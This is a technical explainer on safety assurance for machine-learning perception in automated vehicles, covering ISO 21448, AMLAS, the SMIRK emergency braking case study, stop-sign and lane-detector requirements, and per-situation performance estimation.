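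They also derive requirements for the component as a proof of concept, and these show how hard it is to replace a specification with numbers. The component must be right at least 99 per cent of the time about whether the car is inside its ODD, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also compute its confidence at least five times a second. If each computation counts as a classification, there are 180,000 in ten hours, so 99 per cent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors, while the ten-hour limit allows only one.

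## An emergency braking system with a published safety case

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 assume that a car's intended function is safe. The companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the hazards that this assumption leaves out. ISO (2022) calls the absence of unreasonable risk from these hazards the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), and engineers often call the standard itself SOTIF. ISO gives three typical causes of these hazards: a system perceives its surroundings wrongly, performs poorly when the weather or sensor signals change, or makes decisions that people do not expect. All three are particularly important in systems that use machine learning (ML).

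In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed the standard, then still a draft, while building SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They published the code, the images and the complete safety case for its learned component, so anyone can follow the argument from hazard to evidence.

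### Hazards without a fault

A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit in performance. It causes hazardous behaviour only under a triggering condition, which is a particular circumstance on the road. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The functional insufficiency might be the system's low accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle. Misuse can also be a triggering condition, for instance when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car doesn't react to a stop sign.

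ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know of them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. The examples below are invented.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses in daylight and the car brakes | Tests have shown that the car misses people in thick fog |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered a person on stilts, but the car would brake | The detector would take a certain sign for a lorry, but nobody has driven past it |

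*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes the process as moving hazards between these areas. Engineers move a hazard from unknown to known by identifying it, and from hazardous to safe by mitigating it.

The work runs in a loop:

1. The team specifies the function and analyses its risks. It records any risk that is already acceptable.
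2. For the other risks, the team looks for triggering conditions and judges how the system would respond to them.
3. If the response is unacceptable, the team modifies the function, updates the requirements and starts again. It might improve a sensor, restrict the function to fewer conditions or hand control back to the driver.
4. If the response is acceptable, the team tests the system in the known hazardous scenarios.
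5. The team then searches for unknown hazardous scenarios and estimates how likely the car is to meet any that remain. If the residual risk is too high, it goes back to step 3.

To decide whether the residual risk is low enough, the team needs an acceptance criterion. ISO suggests that a team could derive one from traffic statistics, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres, and then set a validation target, such as an endurance run of a given length without hazardous behaviour. Borg and colleagues give no such accident rate for SMIRK. Their numerical targets apply to single images and short image sequences.

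### Six stages for the learned component

ISO 21448 leaves developers to decide what evidence to collect about a neural network. To decide this, the SMIRK team used AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. AMLAS requires 34 items of evidence. Eleven are inputs, such as a description of the system, and the stages produce the rest. Each stage ends with a written argument for its part of the safety case.

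| Stage | Work | Products, besides the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide what the system's safety demands of the learned component | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into ML safety requirements and review them | ML safety requirements, validation results |
| 3. Data | Specify, generate and check the data | Data requirements and their justification, three data sets, generation log, validation results |
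| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it during development | The model, development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that played no part in training | Verification results and log |
| 6. Deployment | Put the model into the system and test the whole | Integration test results, log of erroneous behaviour |

The three data sets in stage 3 are development data for training, internal test data for the developers' own checks, and verification data for an independent test. For SMIRK, engineers from the Swedish firm Infotiv, who had no part in building the model, led the independent test.

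### A road with one pedestrian

The team made SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) very small so that they could produce a complete safety case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear weather with the sun overhead and no dirt on the sensors. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

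SMIRK uses radar to detect objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. If this falls below four seconds, it sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, an off-the-shelf neural network that draws boxes around objects, which the team trained to find pedestrians. If the network detects a pedestrian, a monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few programmed rules check that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If both checks pass, SMIRK applies full braking power.

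In a HARA workshop, the team identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the severity is very high, but controllability is also very high because the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for something else, which the team calls ghost braking, the severity is high and controllability is very low because the driver cannot counteract the braking. One system safety requirement covers both hazards: SMIRK shall start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

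The team split this into two ML safety requirements. The "if" part requires the component to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is under four seconds. The "only if" part requires it to reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data. The second requirement does not cover the whole hazard, because a shop-window mannequin that closely resembled the pedestrians in the training data could pass the monitor and cause ghost braking.

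### The figures for the detector

The performance requirements apply to pedestrians on or close to the road when the time to collision is under four seconds.

| Property | Requirement | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying pedestrians | 93% | Within 80 m |
| False negative rate | At most 7% | Within 50 m |
| False positives per image | At most 0.1% | Within 80 m |
| Misses in a sequence of five images | No more than one, in 99% of sequences | Within 80 m |
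| Error in the pedestrian's position | At most 50 cm | Within 80 m |
| Speed | At least 10 images a second | Not applicable |

The 80-metre range suits the four-second limit because a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. The 93 per cent figure comes from an example in York's guidance. The team checked in simulation that it suited SMIRK but did not derive it from a road accident rate.

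The limit on sequences allows at most one miss in five images, which span half a second. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 7 per cent of images would break this limit in about 4 per cent of sequences, four times the share allowed. To comply, it could miss only about 3 per cent of images. In practice, misses tend to cluster because consecutive images are nearly identical, and the sequence limit reveals long gaps in detection that an average miss rate does not show.

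Four robustness requirements apply within 50 metres. The component must perform as required throughout the operational design domain (ODD), and it must identify pedestrians in any upright pose, whatever their size or appearance. People sitting or lying on the road are outside its scope. The team added the requirements on size and appearance after engineers from the partner organisations formally inspected the draft.

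### Three adults to learn from

Borg and colleagues list 20 data requirements under four headings: relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, the images must show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres and speeds from zero to 15 km/h. Each labelled box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10 per cent larger than necessary in any dimension. The simulator labels the pixels of every figure it draws, so nobody had to define a pedestrian.

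The team generated the images by running 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, which represented all other objects. The data requirement included pedestrians standing still, but the slowest pedestrian in these scenarios walked at 1 metre a second.

The team used eight human figures, none of them in more than one data set. The development data contained two men and a woman, and the verification data contained a businesswoman, a boy and a male road worker. The detector therefore had to recognise a child and a road worker without having trained on either.

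In experiments during development, the team found that the network needed examples of objects that were not pedestrians to tell people from simple shapes, so the team added images of cylinders to the training data. These images make up 0.23 per cent of the development data.

### The monitor for unfamiliar inputs

A neural network can give a confident answer for an image unlike anything it trained on. SMIRK uses a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, also called an out-of-distribution detector, to reject such images. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The software rejects an image if the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004.

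The team changed the monitor's design twice in response to results. At first, they gave it the whole camera image, which worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog. But a small object made too little difference to the total, so they switched to the part of the image inside the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape. Tests then showed that the monitor could not reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians at close range, so the team turned it off for objects nearer than 10 metres. The ML safety requirement to reject unfamiliar input still has no exception for these objects.

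The monitor also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". If it rejects an object in one image, SMIRK ignores that object in all later images and leaves the braking to the driver. This reduces ghost braking but makes a wrong rejection more dangerous.

### Results, and who the monitor rejected

The independent test used 208,884 images. The limits in this table are those in the original requirements.

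| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences with more than one miss | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row looks low beside the second because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian.

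The detector alone produced too many false positives, but with the monitor, SMIRK rejected every cube and pyramid. Most of the remaining false positives were distant children whom the detector had found but drawn inaccurate boxes around. A detection counts as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half the area they cover together. A false positive in the table is therefore not necessarily ghost braking, because SMIRK would be right to brake for a child even if the box was inaccurate.

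With the monitor, SMIRK's result for sequences is 2.3 per cent, which exceeds the original requirement's limit of 1 per cent. Borg and colleagues count it as a pass because their results tables give the limit as 3 per cent. They do not explain why the two limits differ.

The subgroup results show where the extra misses came from. These percentages, calculated from the published counts, cover all distances.

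| Pedestrians | Missed by detector alone | Missed with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Women | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Children | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Partly outside the picture | 16% | 22% |

The high figure for children comes mostly from distances beyond 80 metres, where the requirements don't apply. Within 80 metres, SMIRK with the monitor missed 0.6 per cent of children. Borg and colleagues discuss the results for children and for people at the edge of the picture, but not the results for men.

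The only man in the verification data is the road worker. The monitor added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them were images of him. His work clothes may be the reason, because the autoencoder had been trained on three adults in other clothes. The team had introduced the monitor to control ghost braking, but it made the other hazard, a missed pedestrian, about 50 times as frequent for the road worker.

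This did not cause a collision in the tests of the complete system. The team ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians, four of them with the road worker, and SMIRK began braking at the first possible image every time. It avoided a collision in 23 scenarios. In one of the other two, the car was still travelling at almost its original speed of 16 metres a second when it hit a pedestrian who had started 20 metres away and run towards it. Both collisions count as passes because the requirement is to start braking. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes, and also passed when the team repeated the scenarios with small random changes.

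The 25 scenarios come from 2,430 possible combinations of figure, starting point, distance, angle and speeds. Six figures and five walking angles alone make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot cover every pair of values, although Borg and colleagues say they do. Only one scenario has a pedestrian heading straight for the car, and it ended in the 16-metre-a-second collision.

### How far the evidence reaches

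SMIRK's safety case is good evidence that a team can carry out all six stages of AMLAS and connect each claim to a test, but much weaker evidence about pedestrian detection on real roads. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated background hardly varies, and nothing appears in it unless the team's scripts put it there. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all the simple shapes have the radar signature of a sphere. The team expects the requirements to carry over to a real car, but says the data and deployment stages would change most.

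Results for the same type of detector can also differ greatly between simulators. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) tested YOLOv5s, trained on a general collection of photographs, in a different simulator from SMIRK's. It consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. SMIRK's detector had never trained on images of children, but its training and test images came from the same simulated road, so its good result with children may depend on that road.

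The industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that could suggest liability, so the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. A carmaker could not omit that record from a safety case for a product on sale.

### Triggering conditions nobody has listed

A list of known triggering conditions says little about the unknown ones, and this is the main objection to the whole approach. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses the difficulty as a formula. Let i be an input, P(i) the probability of meeting it on the road, A(i) the assumptions about operating conditions, and G(i) the guarantee that the system's output must satisfy. The system is acceptably safe if

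Σ P(i) over inputs where A(i) and G(i) hold ÷ Σ P(i) over inputs where A(i) holds ≥ AC

where AC is the acceptance criterion. In words, the guarantee must hold often enough among the situations for which the engineers designed the system. But for a self-driving car nobody fully knows P(i), including how often each triggering condition occurs. Engineers measure the share of test inputs that fail instead, and this only approximates the failure rate on the road. Burton concludes that such tests will typically not be enough on their own, and that developers also need evidence about the causes of errors inside the model.

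Suppose a triggering condition that always defeats the detector arises in one encounter in 10,000. A team that tests 1,000 randomly chosen encounters has a 90 per cent chance of never meeting it. Even if 50 such conditions remained undiscovered, the team would see only about five failures on average.

The loop in ISO 21448 is meant to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. When testers find one, engineers can deal with it. Engineers can also restrict the ODD, which removes many unknown scenarios at once. This is a good reason to run the loop, but the number of conditions found does not show how many remain.

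A team can sometimes estimate how many problems it has missed. The SMIRK team did this for its requirements document by comparing the problems that separate reviewers had noted. If reviewers working independently mostly find the same problems, few are probably left. For driving, the equivalent evidence would be a falling rate of newly discovered problems over long, representative trips. SMIRK cannot provide this evidence because its simulator contains only what the team put in.

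A monitor is a more direct answer because it can reject an input that nobody has listed. Henriksson and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor, none of them an autoencoder, on four networks trained to classify small photographs. When they set each monitor to reject 95 per cent of the images from a different collection, it also rejected between 46 and 72 per cent of the familiar images, depending on the network and the method. On some networks, the monitors did much better with pictures of house numbers, and one network's monitors failed almost completely on random noise. A monitor's performance on one kind of unfamiliar image is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another, and developers can test it only on kinds they have thought of.

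### Searching for failures and changing the requirements

Bennaceur and colleagues start requirements engineering from failure. In their framework, the system's specification and the assumptions about its surroundings should together guarantee that the requirement is met. A failure is a situation that fits the assumptions but breaks the requirement. Engineers can respond by changing the system, the requirement or the assumptions.

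They applied this to a simulated braking system. An evolutionary search combined factors such as pedestrian size, clothing, direction and weather, and favoured combinations that made the car collide, brake late or brake unnecessarily. The detector missed children, and it also did badly in fog and with some kinds of clothing.

In the scenarios that had failed, training the detector further on 1,000 labelled examples of children reduced the collision rate from 100 per cent to zero in normal weather. Fifty examples made almost no difference. The researchers also changed the braking without retraining the detector. SMIRK always brakes at full power once the detector's confidence passes a single threshold, but the changed system braked gently at 30 per cent confidence and fully above 85 per cent. With this change, the car hit children in 2 in 25 runs, down from every run.

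A larger network missed fewer children but braked unnecessarily more often, and it still braked too late at short distances. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the late braking to slower computation. But the larger network took only 1.6 milliseconds longer, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres, so the late braking probably had another cause.

The researchers then used the results to revise the requirements. They added visibility limits to the ODD, set thresholds for delay and confidence, and replaced a single braking requirement with graded ones. These changes make the claims more accurate, but they also let a team meet a requirement by excluding whatever the system does badly. Bennaceur and colleagues guard against this by separating failures in plausible conditions, such as moderate fog, from those in conditions outside the intended domain, such as extreme fog, though people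 still have to decide where that boundary lies.

They don't claim that the search finds every failure or that the cycle of fixes ever ends, since one fix can cause a new failure. The search can find dangerous combinations nobody had considered, but only of factors somebody has written into it. It therefore reduces only part of the unknown area.

### When somebody creates the triggering condition

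Borg and colleagues left attacks out of SMIRK's safety case because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) argues that engineers should analyse accidents together with attacks on perception networks. It combines the HARA with threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the corresponding procedure in the automotive cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

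The analysts start with one description of the perception system and consider five weaknesses of neural networks: poor performance on unfamiliar data, heavy demands on computing power, lack of explainability, implausible outputs, and sensitivity to small changes in the input. For each weakness, they ask how it could cause harm by accident and how an attacker could exploit it. They rate the accidents in the HARA and rate the attacks by impact and feasibility in the TARA.

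A network may fail to recognise an object missing from its training data, whether the object fell off a lorry or somebody put it there on purpose. Pavlitska and colleagues rate deliberate placement as a high risk, along with a sticker that makes the network classify a vehicle as empty road. They find that implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in the air, matter less for accidents than for attacks. The three researchers relied on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts, so their ratings are more useful for finding connections than for ranking risks.

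The combined analysis matters because the two procedures treat rare events differently. A triggering condition that arises by chance once in a million journeys adds little to an average accident rate, but an attacker who discovers it can recreate it at will. SMIRK's monitor may have such a weakness. An attacker would need to make a pedestrian look unfamiliar in only one image to stop SMIRK from braking for that person, because SMIRK never checks an object again after rejecting it.

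## A stop sign detector and the numbers it must meet

The SMIRK team took its 93 per cent accuracy target from an example in published guidance. Such a figure is informative about road safety only if engineers derive it from the harm the vehicle could do. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection*, used stop signs to show why this is hard. A car must identify every stop sign in time to stop comfortably, but a developer can't tell from that requirement how accurate the network must be or what data it needs. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found the same gap in safety cases. Researchers were writing them for single learned components, while the safety requirements applied to the whole driving system, and no argument connected the two.

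ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive specification for AI safety, calls for carmakers to make that connection. Richard Hawkins, one of the York researchers behind AMLAS, worked through an example for BSI, the British standards body, in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025). The learned component in his example finds traffic signs in a self-driving vehicle's camera images, and its safety requirements concern stop signs.

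### What the specification covers

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) adapts two standards to vehicle functions that use AI, mainly machine learning. It tailors ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It also applies to some functions outside ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance.

The specification excludes hazard analysis and risk analysis, which stay with the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. ISO also considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for all AI systems, because the applications vary so much and the technology changes quickly. Each carmaker therefore has to derive its own figures and defend them in a safety case. The work runs roughly as follows:

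1. The vehicle engineers allocate safety requirements to the AI system.
2. The AI team defines the input space, meaning everything the system may receive.
3. The team refines the allocated requirements into AI safety requirements and traces each one to its origin, or to a possible cause of failure.
4. The team sets requirements for the data, collects the data, and designs and trains the component.
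5. The team verifies the component, then validates the AI system inside the vehicle.
6. The team tells the vehicle engineers about any requirement that the system does not fully meet, or meets for only part of the input space.

The team goes back to earlier steps when later ones reveal a problem. After release, the carmaker collects data from the road and periodically re-evaluates the safety case.

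### From missed signs to frames

In Hawkins's example, software first cleans up each video frame and may reject one that is too dark or noisy. The learned component then draws a box around each object and labels it. A database combines these detections with information from other sources, and decision software uses the result to control the vehicle.

The team describes the input space in two ways. The semantic input space is the world the vehicle drives in, including its roads, signs and weather, such as fog. Hawkins defines this space through the ODD. The syntactic input space is the form of the data, such as image size and resolution, so switching to a lower-resolution camera changes it even if the roads stay the same.

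The derivation starts with the number of missed stop signs engineers will accept per 1,000 miles. Hawkins gives no figure. He says the number comes from an analysis in line with ISO 26262, although a count per distance is closer to an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448.

Engineers divide this number by the stop signs they expect in 1,000 miles to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Because the camera sees each sign in many frames, the system architect decides how many detections the vehicle needs before it responds. Finally, engineers use the vehicle's top speed and worst braking performance on a bad road to work out how far away it must recognise a sign.

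Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

| Subject | Requirement on the learned component |
|---|---|
| Missed signs | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres |
| False detections | Where there is no stop sign, do not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame" |
| Position | Detect stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |

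Position matters because a sign for traffic leaving a motorway could make a car on the main carriageway brake.

The wording on false detections is ambiguous. It could mean that the component must correctly report no sign in more than 99 per cent of such frames, which keeps false detections below 1 per cent. It could also mean that the component must never report a false sign with more than 99 per cent confidence, which would permit any number of false detections at 98 per cent confidence. The first reading is more useful as a safety requirement, and the calculations below use it.

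Hawkins describes the steps but does not show the arithmetic that leads from missed signs per 1,000 miles to 95 per cent of frames, so a reader cannot check whether 95 per cent is enough.

### One score for three requirements

Hawkins next turns the three requirements into one ML safety requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. To calculate the average precision for stop signs, a tester gradually lowers the minimum confidence for counting a detection. At each level the tester records recall (the share of real signs found) and precision (the share of detections that are real). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. As in SMIRK's tests, a detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough.

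A network can score 0.90 for the area under its precision-recall curve and still fail the requirement on missed signs. Suppose it finds 90 per cent of the signs in the test images and never reports a false one. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90, so the area is 0.90. If it misses signs equally often at every distance, it detects them in only 90 per cent of frames within 80 metres, below the required 95 per cent.

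A good overlap also doesn't guarantee that the car will locate the sign accurately. Suppose the car judges distance from the size of a sign in the image, and the network draws a box 10 per cent too small in both width and height around a sign 80 metres away. The box still covers 81 per cent of the true box, which is a good overlap, but the car places the sign about 9 metres too far away.

Hawkins warns that composite scores need care and that the team must justify the 0.90 threshold. For position, he asks the team to show that a box with too little overlap also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. But safety depends on the converse, that every position error above 1.2 metres also produces too little overlap, and the undersized box is a counterexample.

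The component must also meet a robustness requirement by maintaining its score of 0.90 across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations, some of which cannot occur.

### German signs and artificial fog

The data requirements follow from the two ML safety requirements. The images must resemble those from the vehicle's own camera, show signs found on UK roads, and cover every viable combination of conditions. Each bounding box must contain the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it. The data must also include the same number of examples of each sign in the British regulations.

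The example uses about 52,000 images of German road signs in 43 classes. The team removes signs that do not apply in the UK, but the dataset still lacks British signs that Germany does not use. The team also merges the rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards some of the many speed limit signs. An average class has about 1,200 images, fewer than the 1,728 combinations of conditions. The team adds synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and checks a random sample of the AI's output.

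Developers train many candidates, starting from a network that an autonomous truck had used. They keep those that meet both ML safety requirements on internal test data, then choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. Other people create the verification data, adding images at the extremes of each condition and images of combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

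Hawkins wants the component to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. The published test measures the network's score as software adds more haze to the images. The chosen network scores at least 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, but there is no human result to compare this with.

The team must report known insufficiencies such as this limit. Vehicle engineers might then bar the car from driving in fog above a certain density. But 0.5 is a setting in an image-processing method, so they would first have to relate it to visibility on a road, and the car would need a way to measure that visibility.

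### What 95 per cent of frames permits

This example tests the three requirements. A car meets 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles and approaches each at 36 mph, a speed held constant to keep the arithmetic simple. The car covers the last 80 metres in five seconds with a camera that takes 10 frames a second, so the camera captures each sign in 50 frames. The engineers accept one missed sign in 10,000 miles, which is 1 in 5,000 signs.

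Suppose the component misses the sign in 5 per cent of frames and each miss is independent of the others. The probability of missing it in all 50 frames is 0.05⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10⁶⁵. Even if the car needs five detections in one particular group of ten frames, it fails at only about 1 sign in 360,000.

On a real road, however, misses cluster because a sign that is faded in one frame is faded in all 50. Suppose the component detects 475 of the 500 signs in every frame and never detects the other 25. It still detects signs in 95 per cent of frames and meets the requirement, but the car misses 25 signs in 1,000 miles, 250 times the number the engineers accept.

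The average also gives too much weight to easy frames. A car that waits for a minute in a queue near a clearly visible sign collects 600 frames, as many as on 12 ordinary approaches. Including more queues in a test drive would therefore improve the result without making the car safer.

False detections cause a similar problem. At 10 frames a second, a 1 per cent error rate means an average of 360 false detections an hour. If these errors were independent, a car that waited for five detections in ten frames before stopping would stop wrongly less than once in 1,000 hours. But an advertising board that looks like a stop sign may cause a false detection in all 50 frames as the car approaches. Seven such boards an hour would produce 350 false detections in 36,000 frames, which is within the 1 per cent limit, and could make the car stop seven times.

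The position requirement does not specify the share of frames or signs for which the component must meet the limit. Averaging over frames reduces random errors but does not correct for a misaligned camera. If someone knocks the camera one degree sideways, every sign 80 metres away appears 1.4 metres out of place in the same direction.

Engineers can close these gaps by adding requirements that count signs or events and apply over a window of frames. The table below assumes comfortable braking at 3 metres per second squared, which stops a car travelling at 36 mph in 43 metres. The limits in the table are also illustrative.

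| Gap | Added requirement |
|---|---|
| The component never detects certain signs | For all but 1 in 5,000 signs, detect the sign in at least five of ten consecutive frames before the car is 43 metres away |
| A false detection persists | Where there is no sign, produce five detections in ten consecutive frames no more than once in 1,000 hours |
| The position is consistently wrong | For all but 1 in 5,000 signs, keep the average position over the ten frames within 1.2 metres of the true position |

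SMIRK's limit on misses in a sequence uses a similar but shorter window.

A requirement per sign takes much more testing to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that the component misses no more than 1 sign in 5,000, testers need to show it about 15,000 different signs without a miss. Ten thousand frames of the same 200 signs count as only 200 towards that total.

A vehicle may also have other ways to find a sign. Hawkins mentions combining the camera's detections with the GPS location, and a map could show some signs that the camera misses. The engineers could then accept more misses from the camera, but they would still have to count misses by sign rather than by frame. This is because a map helps only where it is correct about the signs that the camera misses, and averages over frames don't show which signs those are.

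### Tracing a lane detector to one failure in 100 million hours

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the same university, starts with a target for the vehicle and includes runs of frames in its requirements. The vehicle is a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane on a US highway. A learned component finds the lane markings, a tracker estimates the car's position from them, and a controller steers.

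The car must stay within its safe area with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is about one failure in 100 million hours. The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.7 metres, so a centred car has 0.95 metres on each side. The researchers use these dimensions and the car's motion to derive a limit for perception. The error in the car's sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. When the camera loses the markings, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier ones for up to 0.94 seconds. This limit is also given as 94 frames, which implies 100 frames a second, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds.

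The researchers write each component requirement using a template with fields for the operating context, the quantity measured, its limit, the number of frames over which the limit applies, and the permitted probability of failure. A requirement per stop sign would fit this template well because the number of frames has its own field.

They also distinguish errors by how long they last. An isolated miss may be tolerable. But if the network always fails on a certain input, they argue that developers must eliminate the failure instead of assigning it a probability. If the team finds a reproducible failure during validation, it must repeat the safety process. Under this rule, finding a single stop sign that the detector consistently misses would reopen the safety case, even if the average remained above 95 per cent.

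For errors that may persist because consecutive frames are similar, the researchers assume that the failure probability grows by a factor of 1.05 and must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ over 143 frames. They conclude that the component may be wrong in at most 2.7 per cent of frames. The paper leaves the full derivations to later work, and its figures do not lead to this result. Growth of 5 per cent a frame over 143 frames multiplies a probability by about 1,070, which would turn 0.027 into 29, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

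Shahbeigi and colleagues calculated an error limit of 2.7 per cent, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973. Their final requirement is an accuracy of 0.889, which allows the component to be wrong in 11.1 per cent of frames, about four times the calculated limit. They explain that they balanced the stricter figure against other protections in the car and validation results, but they don't say how much each contributed.

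The researchers also require a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. These figures depend partly on a limit of 0.798 on the share of frames in which the component reports no marking. The researchers do not explain this limit, but 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the kind of result that independent frames would give. The limit may therefore rely on the assumption that frames are independent, which the researchers set out to avoid.

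The last requirement limits the mean squared error in the position of the markings to 0.66 metres, but a squared error has units of square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the perception requirement allows.

The case study shows clearly how to trace a written requirement from the vehicle to the network and where to include persistent errors. The numerical links between the requirements are much weaker, and the accuracy of 0.889 does not establish that the car would meet its target of 10⁻⁸.

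### The same calculation for a runway sign

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, by Pai (2025) at NASA's Ames Research Center, derives the requirements for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign, and shows all the arithmetic. The method applies equally well to a car that must recognise a sign in several frames.

The safety assessment permits a missed sign with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or 1 in 5,000. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

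P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent. He defends the calculation as a way to set requirements but says engineers must not assume independence when they verify those requirements. He also argues that random errors lie between perfect performance and consistent failure, so the resulting requirements are a minimum that meets the safety target.

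This defence works only if engineers verify the failure probability per sign as well as per image. A network that misses every image of one sign in ten meets the requirement of 0.1 per image, but its failure probability per sign is also 0.1, which is 500 times the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Pai keeps that limit as a separate requirement, and testing it on real image sequences would expose the problem.

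Pai also calculates that testers need at least 26,393 independent, representative images to estimate the miss rate per image to within 0.012, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. Successive images of one sign would not count as independent. His calculation leaves out false detections because he assumes no other object nearby resembles the sign. He notes that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

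### Different figures for different conditions

Even with a requirement per sign, a single average can hide poor performance in certain conditions. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the ODD into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and estimate performance separately in each. A carmaker could collect evidence for these estimates while the component runs without controlling the car.

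Suppose the component has succeeded r times and failed s times in one situation. With a neutral starting assumption, the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

- Estimated success rate = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)
- Uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The imaginary results have little effect on the estimate unless real evidence is scarce. If the car cannot identify the situation with certainty, the method divides the evidence between the possible situations. For example, if the car estimates an 80 per cent probability of rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

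Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles with known failure rates, and the estimates converged on those rates. They then tested a newer version of YOLO, the family of networks that Hawkins and the SMIRK team used, on photographs from a public driving collection. The results for people were:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
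| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall rate of 0.653 appears very certain, but it is little guide to how the network performs in fog at dawn or dusk, where it missed 17 of 22 people. A sample of 22 is too small to estimate the failure rate precisely, so the carmaker could collect more data in these conditions or keep the car from driving in them. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate estimates, they got the same overall rate but with about 21 times the uncertainty, because they no longer treated all the evidence as interchangeable.

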